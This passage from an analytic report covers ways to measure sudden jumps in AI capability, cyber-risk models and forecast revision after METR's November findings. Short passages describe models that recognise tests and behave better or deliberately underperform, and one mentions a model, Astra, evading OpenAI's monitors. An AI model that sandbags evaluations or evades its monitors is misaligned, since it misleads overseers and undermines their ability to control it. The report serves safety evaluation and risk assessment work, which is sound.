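Weak elicitation can also hide ability. Testers often let a model work alone, but users guide it, correct it and try again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. An assessor who measured only unaided success could miss many of those tasks. Testing a model unaided is reasonable when the danger is a model acting alone, but it underestimates what a skilled criminal could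 do with the model's help. Testers also have to distinguish inability from refusal, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, because a model that declines to help with an attack may still know how to carry it out.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If it behaves better than in ordinary use, testers will underestimate how often it breaks rules. If it deliberately does badly, they will underestimate its ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* predicts that stronger models will become more aware of when they are being evaluated or trained. Testers can disguise their tests, compare the results with records of real use, or train the model further on a task to see whether hidden ability appears. They can also look for odd patterns, such as failing easy tasks but passing hard ones of the same type. None of these checks can rule out deliberate failure by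 a sufficiently capable model.

Outsiders also can't test a model that a company uses only internally. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the three unreleased Anthropic models in METR's study were all stronger than any public one. Even for public models, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may delay a measurement for some time after release or prevent it altogether. The strongest model with a published time horizon may therefore be well behind the strongest one in use.

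In these circumstances people fall back on measures that only the developer can collect.

### Asking the staff

A developer can ask its employees within hours how much faster a new model makes them. Anthropic's staff reported about a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls in October that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast.

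METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. For example, someone who writes code 12 times as fast but spends half the working day on other things finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast. The company's gain is even smaller, because experiments also need computation.

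People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Models are much better now and users are more practised, so the direction of the error may have changed. But the trial is a good reason to doubt any figure based only on impressions.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November update to the September report, describes a more careful survey question, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a researcher who would give up 40% of the team to keep the agents believes that the agents make each remaining person at least 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7,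 times as productive.

By the same calculation, someone who really believed in a 12-fold gain should be willing to give up 11 of every 12 colleagues. The surveys covered different companies and asked different questions, so their answers don't directly contradict each other. Still, asking people what they would give up may discourage the careless answers people give in a quick poll. The answers are still opinions, and a researcher might value an agent for making work more pleasant or for saving effort on minor tasks.

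Staff polls are most useful as an alarm. If a developer asks the same people the same question for every model, and their answers suddenly triple, it should find out why, even though it can't conclude that research is going three times as fast.

### Success on the company's own work

Developers can also check how often agents complete the work that employees give them. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of its agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

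These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's scale. If each group of tasks is placed at its middle length on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. Two groups of tasks are too few to check how well the curve fits. The result is consistent with Naam's view that agents at OpenAI complete much shorter tasks than benchmark results imply, but it suggests that their progress is only somewhat slower.

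The average also combines very different success rates for different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for more categories from August to October, including 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. It also notes that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

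Because of these differences, the average can rise even if the agents get no better at any kind of work. If half the tasks researchers assign are monitoring and half are writing such code, the overall success rate is 52%. If they shift to 70% monitoring and 30% code, it rises to 63%. The average can also fall even though the agents have improved, because researchers may trust a strong new model with harder problems. A developer can correct for much of this by reporting each kind of work separately or by holding the mix constant.

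Success is also hard to judge. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded the uncertain ones. If a fifth of all tasks were uncertain and 46% of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The task lengths were also estimates.

A developer can collect this information continuously as employees work, but only once a new model has enough users. OpenAI's September chart excludes any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users. By that standard, a model restricted to 40 employees after a sudden jump would have no points on the chart. Restricting access this way is the safest early arrangement, but it is also the slowest way to obtain this measure.

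Usage records are available sooner. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. These figures show that people find the agents worth using, but a falling price, a new policy or a wasteful agent could raise them without any gain in capability.

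### How well a model predicts text

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure based on perplexity, which doesn't depend on tasks. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text, then train it further to make it a useful assistant. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower number means better prediction. If the model always assigns a 50% probability to the token that comes next, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

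OpenAI published the scores as log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability) over the tokens in the test text. With the usual natural logarithm, a perplexity of 2 corresponds to 0.69. On the company's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Recent models have fallen below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking mathematical results. He expects major new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't claim to know what they will be.

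The main advantage of perplexity is that a developer can measure it while the base model is still in training, before anyone has built an assistant or a harness around it. It also doesn't rely on a set of tasks that a strong model can exhaust, although scores must eventually level off. A developer could therefore take an unusually large drop in perplexity as a warning to prepare tests and restrictions before the finished model exists.

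Perplexity's greatest weakness as a measure is that it covers only the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that teaching a model to reason in writing greatly increases its capability without lowering its perplexity. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived during that period, along with a clear jump on other measures that a developer watching only perplexity would have missed.

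Some of what people write is unpredictable, so the score has a lower limit, but no one knows what it is. If the limit for OpenAI's code is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 removed almost half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.3, the same fall removed about a quarter. Equal drops in perplexity therefore don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability, and Pachocki expects smaller drops to matter more as models approach the limit.

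Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently. If one company's method produces 10% fewer tokens from the same text, its model will score about 0.89 per token when another model that predicts the whole text equally well scores 0.80. Developers could fix this by dividing the total score by the number of characters instead. It is harder to correct for the possibility that OpenAI's code resembles one company's training data more than another's.

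Microsoft has shown that some comparison between companies' models is possible. HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's dataset, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* says that the head of Microsoft's AI division doesn't think scores from different companies are directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

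Pachocki also wants developers to agree on a perplexity limit that they won't pass until they can monitor models better. The evidence so far supports a more modest use of perplexity, as an early sign that an unusually strong base model is coming. Risk assessors still need other tests to find out what the finished system can do.

### The first day, week and month

A developer has to choose measures according to how soon it needs the answer.

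| Deadline | What to measure | What the results decide |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Old and new models on the same automated tests; the hardest existing tasks in the dangerous field; the base model's perplexity | Which restrictions to impose |
| First week | The same field with the best available harness, new unpublished tasks and expert testers | Whether to keep, tighten or relax them |
| First month | Longer tasks with human times; trials of people with and without the model; success on real work by type | What replaces the provisional assessment |

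On the first day, testers should look for failures. If the new model consistently fails at tasks well below the dangerous level, even with help, they have some basis for an upper bound on its ability. If it passes nearly everything, the results show only that the tests are too easy, and testers should treat its ability in that field as unbounded until they have harder tests. They can poll staff at the same time with almost no effort, but they should not take reassurance from a low result.

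During the first week, testers should focus on the field with the greatest potential harm. Ten new, difficult cybersecurity tasks will help more with a decision about hacking risk than another hundred general questions. Testers should report the best result alongside the like-for-like result, and score cheating in more than one way. An expert who spends several days trying to make the model succeed may find abilities that automated tests missed.

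A month is enough time to run a modest trial with people, but perhaps not to create a new set of very long tasks. A 100-hour task takes a full-time worker two and a half weeks, and someone then has to check the result. Developers therefore need to recruit participants and write the longest tasks before a jump in capability happens. They also need to keep some of those tasks unpublished and unused until a model can solve all the others.

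## Re-estimating the risk

Capability tests produce success rates, but the people who decide whether to release a model need to know how much more harm to expect from it. A risk model connects the two by laying out the steps from a system's capability, through attempts and safeguards, to harm, with a probability or range for each step. After a jump in capability, an analyst checks each figure to see whether the new model changes it.

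For people who misuse a model to attack computer networks, the earlier formula for expected harm needs one more link, for safeguards:

expected harm = attempts × chance that the attack works × chance that safeguards fail × loss per success

The safeguards here are the developer's own, such as refusals and monitoring. They have to fail before an attacker gets the model's help.

### Which links the jump changes

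*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attempted attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. AI can raise both, because easier attacks attract new attackers and faster attacks let each attacker make more attempts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from early 2025 in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. An estimate that counted only skilled criminals would have left this person out.

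Test results bear most directly on the chance that an attack works, but an analyst has to convert them into a probability, because an AI that passes a benchmark can't necessarily break into a company. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps and match the steps to benchmarks. They then ask experts how likely a given criminal group would be to complete a step if a particular benchmark task were the hardest one its AI could solve, and repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model arrives, the analyst uses its score to look up a new probability for each step.

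A benchmark can show the limit of a model's capability only while it contains tasks that the model fails. If the model solves every task, the hardest one gives only a minimum estimate of its capability. Claude Mythos Preview reached that point on one set of cyber tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

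Safeguards are the easiest part of the risk estimate to forget, because the developer may not have changed them. But a failure rate measured on an older model may not hold for a stronger one, as Astra's occasional evasion of OpenAI's monitors showed.

The loss per successful attack can also change if a stronger model helps attackers reach larger and better-defended victims. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven. No single factor was the main cause across the nine.

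Experts may need up to a month of part-time work to estimate the figures for one kind of attack, so a developer has to build its risk model before a jump happens. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of the experts. The models were much faster, but their estimates of total risk were lower than the experts' and were given with more certainty. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but the gap widened as the benchmark tasks got harder, so it is largest at the high capability levels that matter after a jump.

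### A worked example

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year with a model's help. A new model raises the chance that an attack works from 12% to 54%, as in the earlier example of a 20-step task. In tests with the old model, the safeguards failed 10% of the time.

| Case | Attempts | Attack works | Safeguards fail | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |
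| New model, safeguards as good as before | 100 | 54% | 10% | 5.4 |
| New model, safeguards weaker | 100 | 54% | 30% | 16 |
| The same, with twice as many attempts | 200 | 54% | 30% | 32 |

If nobody has re-tested the safeguards against the new model, the analyst can't rule out the third row. The gain in capability multiplies the expected successes by 4.5, and the weaker safeguards multiply them by another 3. The weaker safeguards add more expected successes than the gain in capability does, because they triple a figure that has already grown. The developer would learn little by spending a month finding out whether attacks work 54% or 60% of the time, because that would change the second row only from 5.4 to 6.

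Re-testing the safeguards can be much quicker. If testers make 29 realistic attempts to get past them and none works, the failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. If 3 attempts in 30 work, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. These figures hold only if the testers use the new model and try as hard as real attackers would.

The ratios are the same for rarer and more destructive attacks. With one attempt a year instead of 100, attackers would succeed about once every 83 years using the old model, once every 19 years using the new one, and once every 6 years if the safeguards were also weaker.

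### Two ways to update the estimate

In the example, the analyst has to decide which figures to change. The two main methods researchers have proposed for doing this systematically are scenario-based estimation and Bayesian networks.

Murray and colleagues use scenario-based estimation, in which analysts build a separate chain for each combination of attacker, target and type of attack. For each link, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. A computer repeatedly picks a value for each link from these ranges and calculates the total harm, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses. When a benchmark score changes, the analyst replaces the figures that the experts tied to that benchmark and runs the calculation again. Every other figure stays the same until someone revises it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge,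 for example, that their method does not connect the chance of success with the number of attackers.

A Bayesian network makes such connections explicit in a diagram where each variable is a node and arrows show which variables influence which. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When an analyst enters new evidence at one node, software recalculates the probabilities for all the nodes connected to it.

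Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is strong, meaning that attacks work 54% of the time and safeguards fail 30% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and no more dangerous than the old model, with rates of 12% and 10%. In 100 attempts, the expected number of successes is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 16.2 = 4.2. If the model then passes a test that 80% of strong models and 20% of weak ones would pass, the chance that it is strong rises to 50%, and the expected successes rise to 8.7. Averaging each rate separately, to 33% and 20%, and then multiplying them would give only 6.6 successes, about a quarter too low, because both rates are higher if the model is strong.

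The network also lets us infer capability from how well the safeguards perform. If they fail in a single test, the chance that the model is strong rises from 50% to 75%. An incident can therefore change the estimate of capability without a new capability test.

The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues calculate their totals with a simple Bayesian network. In practice, they differ in how many connections the analyst includes. In their paper on the expert workshop, Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Ideally, an analyst would include that connection. But estimating connections takes a lot of work. Five parameters have 10 possible pairs, and ten have 45. A node with ten yes-or-no influences needs a table covering 1,024 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, so they are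 poor at representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

Neither method will detect an attack that nobody thought to include. Murray and colleagues admit that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues warn that analysts must regularly review a network's structure as well as its figures. A jump is a good time to do this, because it may make a new kind of attack possible.

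In the first weeks after a jump, a developer can get much of the benefit of a network from the simpler method by calculating the whole chain twice, once with every link set for a weak model and once for a strong one, and weighting the two results by how likely each case is.

### The register of assumptions

People easily forget that a number is based on an assumption once it is part of a calculation. The register that the workshop participants proposed guards against this by recording the assumption behind each figure, the evidence for it and how confident the analysts are. The register can also supply triggers.

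A register for the worked example might look like this:

| Figure | Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reopen if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attempts a year | Only skilled criminals try | Last year's incident reports | Low | Usage logs show novices trying |
| Attack works 54% of the time | Real networks resemble the test network | 50 simulated attacks | Medium | A new version or harness scores higher |
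| Safeguards fail 10% of the time | They work as well on the new model as on the old | 30 tests with the old model | Low | Anyone gets past them |
| Loss of $1 million per success | Victims are small firms | Insurance claims | Medium | Attackers breach a large firm |

The third row shows the weakness in the estimate before anyone runs another test, because the evidence comes from the wrong model.

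To keep a register current, someone needs the right information and the authority to act on it. The workshop paper lists threat intelligence, incident databases and records of how attackers use models as useful sources. A developer can see its own usage records, but much of the other information belongs to governments and security companies.

### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes a test called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version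 of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

Mythos Preview made 38% more progress on average than Opus 4.6. But an intruder who gets stuck halfway does not control the network and can't, for example, shut down the whole company. If most of the loss comes from a completed takeover, the expected harm depends on how often the model finishes. The models went from completing no takeovers to completing three in ten attempts, and then six in ten.

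Average progress is still useful as an early warning, and an unfinished attack can do damage. The intruder may already have stolen passwords, or a skilled person may be able to take over where the model got stuck. But for an attacker without those skills, a model that can complete the attack is far more useful than one that almost can.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate between about 7% and 65%, and six with a rate between about 26% and 88%. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, though the later version also finished a second simulation that no model had finished before. The AI Security Institute notes that a capability jump can come from a later version of the same model, without a new release. It also found that results were still improving at the largest computing budget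 it allowed, so an attacker with more money might succeed more often.

The test was also easier than a real attack in other ways. The networks were small, and the attacker was already inside. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

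Even modest defences could make a large difference. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of stopping an attack at each of the 32 steps. About 19% of attacks (0.95^32) would get past them, so a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%. If attackers also got into only one network in five to begin with, the success rate would fall to about 2%. But an automated attack is easy to repeat, and an attacker who tried 100 such networks would still expect about two successes.

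An analyst should therefore estimate the chance that an attack works separately for weakly defended and well-defended targets, rather than put 60% straight into the chain. The range should be much wider for well-defended targets. The institute is building tests with active defences, which should help to narrow that range.

### What may hold the harm back

A model can get much better at most of an attack and still be held back by one difficult step. If three steps succeed 50%, 50% and 20% of the time, the whole attack works 5% of the time. Raising the first two to 95% brings the total to 18%, and even raising them to 100% would bring it only to 20%. Defenders may therefore gain the most from protecting the third step, but they can't assume it will stay difficult. In Murray and colleagues' nine cyber models, getting into a network was among the three types of step where AI helped most, and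 the institute's simulations leave that step out.

Attackers may also be slow to adopt a new model. Some won't have access to it, and others may see little reason to abandon methods that already work. If only a quarter of the attempts in the worked example used the new model, the expected number of successes would be about 2.3 instead of 5.4. With the weaker safeguards, it would be about 5 instead of 16. But this delay can be short. Jackson and colleagues describe a second case, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. In the extortion case from earlier that year, people had directed much more of the operation.

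Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, and the AI Security Institute says defenders have reported significant advances. If repairs halved the chance that an attack works, from 54% to 27%, the expected number of successes would fall from 5.4 to 2.7. However, analysts should count a defence only once it is in place, because flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and the small, weakly defended organisations most exposed to these attacks may be the slowest to fix them.

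### The objection of false precision

Multiplying uncertain figures can produce an estimate that looks more precise than it is. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They also warn that a company has an incentive to produce a low estimate if it may release a model only when the estimated risk is below a limit. They recommend that companies base decisions mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact cyber figures yet, and participants in the workshop worried that adding detail to a model can create a false sense of accuracy.

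These are good reasons to distrust a single figure, but leaving out numbers does not remove the guesswork. A company that says a model does not "significantly" increase risk has also made an estimate, but one that is much harder to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay flat, people can look for the mistaken assumption. Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer could spot bad figures, a check nobody could run on the word "significantly". They secretly altered 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three, though he was the only reviewer they tested.

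Numbers also help experts see where they disagree. In the cyber study, estimates varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities. Research on those quantities might therefore do more to settle the disagreement than another benchmark would.

Risk estimates for rare disasters are harder to correct because there may be no past cases to check them against. Even for common attacks, AI capabilities and criminals' methods change at the same time, so it is difficult to tell what caused a rise in losses. The estimated totals are also likely to be too low if analysts modelled only some possible attacks or gave too little weight to very large losses. An underestimate can still help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it is a poor basis for declaring a model safe.

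The decision determines how precise an estimate has to be. If a company will accept at most 2 expected successes a year, the new model in the example is over the limit at both 5.4 and 16, so a narrower range wouldn't change the decision. If it will accept 10, the decision depends on whether the safeguards fail more than about 18.5% of the time. Fifteen realistic tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below that level.

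## Revising forecasts

A risk estimate covers the models that exist today, but a developer also has to forecast when a more dangerous model will arrive. That forecast determines how large a safety buffer the developer needs and how much time it has to build safeguards. Most of these forecasts extend a past trend. After a jump in capability, the forecaster has to decide how much of that trend still applies, often with only one or two new scores.

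### Old data or new data

Economists face the same problem after a structural break, when a financial crisis or a new policy changes how an economy behaves. In *Forecasting Non-stationary Economic Time Series* (1999), Michael Clements and David Hendry argue that most serious forecasting failures come from unexpected shifts in a series' average level. A forecaster who keeps using the old average after such a shift will repeatedly err in the same direction.

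Discarding all the data from before a step change can make a forecast worse, as Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann explain in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2007). The old data bias the forecast towards the past, but a handful of new observations may reflect measurement error more than the new trend. Keeping some of the old data often gives a smaller error overall.

Suppose scores used to rise by 15.5 points a year, and a forecaster has two scores from after the break, three months apart and each typically off by 2 points. If the pace has doubled, the old rate is too low by 15.5 points a year. A rate calculated from the two new scores alone is typically off by about 11 points, whether or not the pace has changed. The average of the two rates is typically off by about 10 points if the pace has doubled and about 6 if it hasn't.

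One way to make this compromise, favoured by Clements and Hendry, is to adjust the starting level. If the new model scores 5.4 points above the line, the forecaster adds 5.4 to every later forecast and leaves the slope alone. If the level has shifted, the adjustment corrects the forecast after a single observation. If the model was an outlier, the adjustment adds an error of 5.4 points to every later forecast, and if the slope has changed, the forecast soon falls behind again.

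A forecaster can also fit the line with more weight on recent scores. If the weights halve with every six months of age, a score from two years ago counts one-sixteenth as much as one from today. The line then shifts towards a new trend without the forecaster having to specify when the break happened. A shorter half-life makes the forecast respond faster to a change but also makes it more sensitive to noise.

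Averaging over hypotheses requires the forecaster to state possible explanations for the jump, which the other two methods do not. The forecaster makes a separate forecast for each explanation, weights each forecast by how likely its explanation is, and changes the weights as new models are released.

### Three explanations, weighted

The numbers in this example are close to those for Claude Mythos Preview, but the second model is imaginary. The old slope is 15.5 points a year, and the new model lies 5.4 points above the line. The forecaster gives a 40% chance that the new model is an outlier, 40% that the level has shifted, and 20% that the slope has doubled, so that progress continues from the new model at 31 points a year.

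Three months later another model appears, 8 points above the old line, with a typical measurement error of 2 points. If it was an outlier that caused the first jump, this model should have been back on the line. After a level shift it should have been 5.4 points above, and with a doubled slope 5.4 + 15.5 ÷ 4, or about 9.3. If errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of the result under each explanation is proportional to:

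e^(−(8 − prediction)² ÷ (2 × 2²))

The forecaster multiplies each prior weight by this likelihood, then divides by the total so that the new weights add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Prior weight | Predicted score | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 40% | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | about 0% |
| Level shift | 40% | 5.4 | 0.43 | 0.172 | 51% |
| Doubled slope | 20% | 9.3 | 0.82 | 0.163 | 49% |

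At month six, the best model would be 5.4 points above the old line under a level shift and 13.15 points above it under a doubled slope. The expected distance is 0.51 × 5.4 + 0.49 × 13.15, or about 9 points. Before the second model appeared, the same calculation gave 4.8 points.

One explanation predicts about 5 and the other about 13, and the two are almost equally likely. Neither predicts 9. A developer setting its safety buffer should plan for 13.

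The second score all but rules out an outlier, but it favours the doubled slope over the level shift by only 1.9 to 1, so the forecaster's starting weights still matter a great deal. Someone who began with 60% on an outlier, 35% on a level shift and 5% on a doubled slope would now give the doubled slope 21% and expect about 7 points at month six. Someone who began with 20, 30 and 50% would give it 76% and expect about 11. Both have reasoned correctly from the same data. A score at month six would bring their forecasts closer together, because by then the predictions of the two remaining explanations differ by almost 8 points instead of 4.

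For simplicity, the example treats the first score as exact. If that score is as noisy as the second, the weights become about 59% for the level shift and 41% for the doubled slope. The example also leaves out the possibility that the pace keeps rising, which some forecasters came to expect in November.

### The record from January to August

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks, and gave a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of about five hours and applied the trend since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year. That gave a little under 20 hours, which she raised to 24 in case the pace had increased.

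Seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra (2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, after METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. She did not take the estimate literally because the measurement was so noisy. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take a person over eight hours. Agents had also written a C compiler and ported a large game, which would take a person weeks or months.

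Her new guess of 100 hours required either a true horizon above 12 hours in February or growth faster than a doubling every four months. Starting from 12 hours, two doublings a year lead to about 38 hours in December, which is inside her original range, and a doubling every four months leads to about 68. She gave a reason to expect rapid growth at the top of the scale. People usually split a project of many months into smaller tasks, so agents that can handle 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on much larger projects, though she doubted that this would work fully.

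Other forecasters were also too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. By May, models had nearly reached its median forecasts for the end of 2026.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress with a detailed simulation, revised its forecasts in stages. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward the dates for the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

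Kokotajlo had changed two inputs. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year of work instead of three. The change in doubling time matters more. From a horizon of about an hour, three working years is between 12 and 13 doublings away, so shortening each by a month and a half brings the date forward by about 19 months. Lowering the requirement to one year removes only about one and a half doublings, or nine months at the old pace. The group's simulation is more complicated because it also accounts for AI speeding up the research.

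By August the AI Futures Project had improved its model and felt "somewhat more confident", with timelines only slightly shorter than before. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected slower progress. On 26 July their forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a system that passes a fixed set of tests, and October 2032 for a harder version that includes assembling a model car. These forecasts predate METR's November report, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to it.

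New evidence had also pushed forecasts later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, lengthened his timelines because he had thought unusually fast progress quite plausible that year and hadn't seen it. He concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably need a breakthrough large enough to break the trend. He also saw a reasonable case that steady progress made automation by 2033 more likely, because it made the trend easier to trust, but he judged that the lack of unusually fast progress counted for more. Had he decided otherwise, the same evidence would have lowered his probability of automation before 2028 and raised his probability of automation by 2033, and a single median would not have shown both changes.

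### After METR's November report

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its previous level. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November.

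Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. The group's members also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Their April medians were for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, so the gap between those dates and the new ones doesn't by itself show how much their forecasts have changed.

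The group got one of its new dates by keeping its existing model and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. That date moved later when the simulations also had to match a milder acceleration in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

This kind of filtering is the three-explanation method on a larger scale, and it works only if the model includes the right explanation. If something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model itself may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure of a model that gave the result a 4% chance, and 10% sure of a rival that gave it 40%. After the result, the two models are about equally likely, and the few futures from the first model that survive the filtering may have reached the right number for the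 wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion.

The filter also treats an uncertain estimate as fact. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were only 1.3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it raised the pace to about 1.24 times the old one, which should be much less surprising under the August model than 1.7 times.

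Cotra (2026) changed her forecast at least as much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers develop, and from more training computation. She estimates that for AI to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments, and if these matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so she guesses that researchers must now be working about ten times as fast. She writes that if each gain leads to the next, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

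In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) separates two questions that others had run together. He updates strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. An earlier version examined each link in the feedback loop separately. Davidson now thinks that a rise in capability adds much more research labour than he had believed, but he learned less about whether that labour is useful without more computation. A doubled pace of progress rules out the view that computation is already a severe bottleneck, but computation could become one later. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should instead conclude that research effort produces more progress than expected, since the acceleration must have some cause.

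Zvi Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because he had already believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their pace. He was surprised that others were surprised, and noted that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting and others are making updates they should have made months ago. He advises against plans that work only if the crucial events happen in 2027, or only if they don't.

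The economist Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he points out that METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but not faster growth in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in experimental computation multiplies the pace by 1.24, with no further help from AI.

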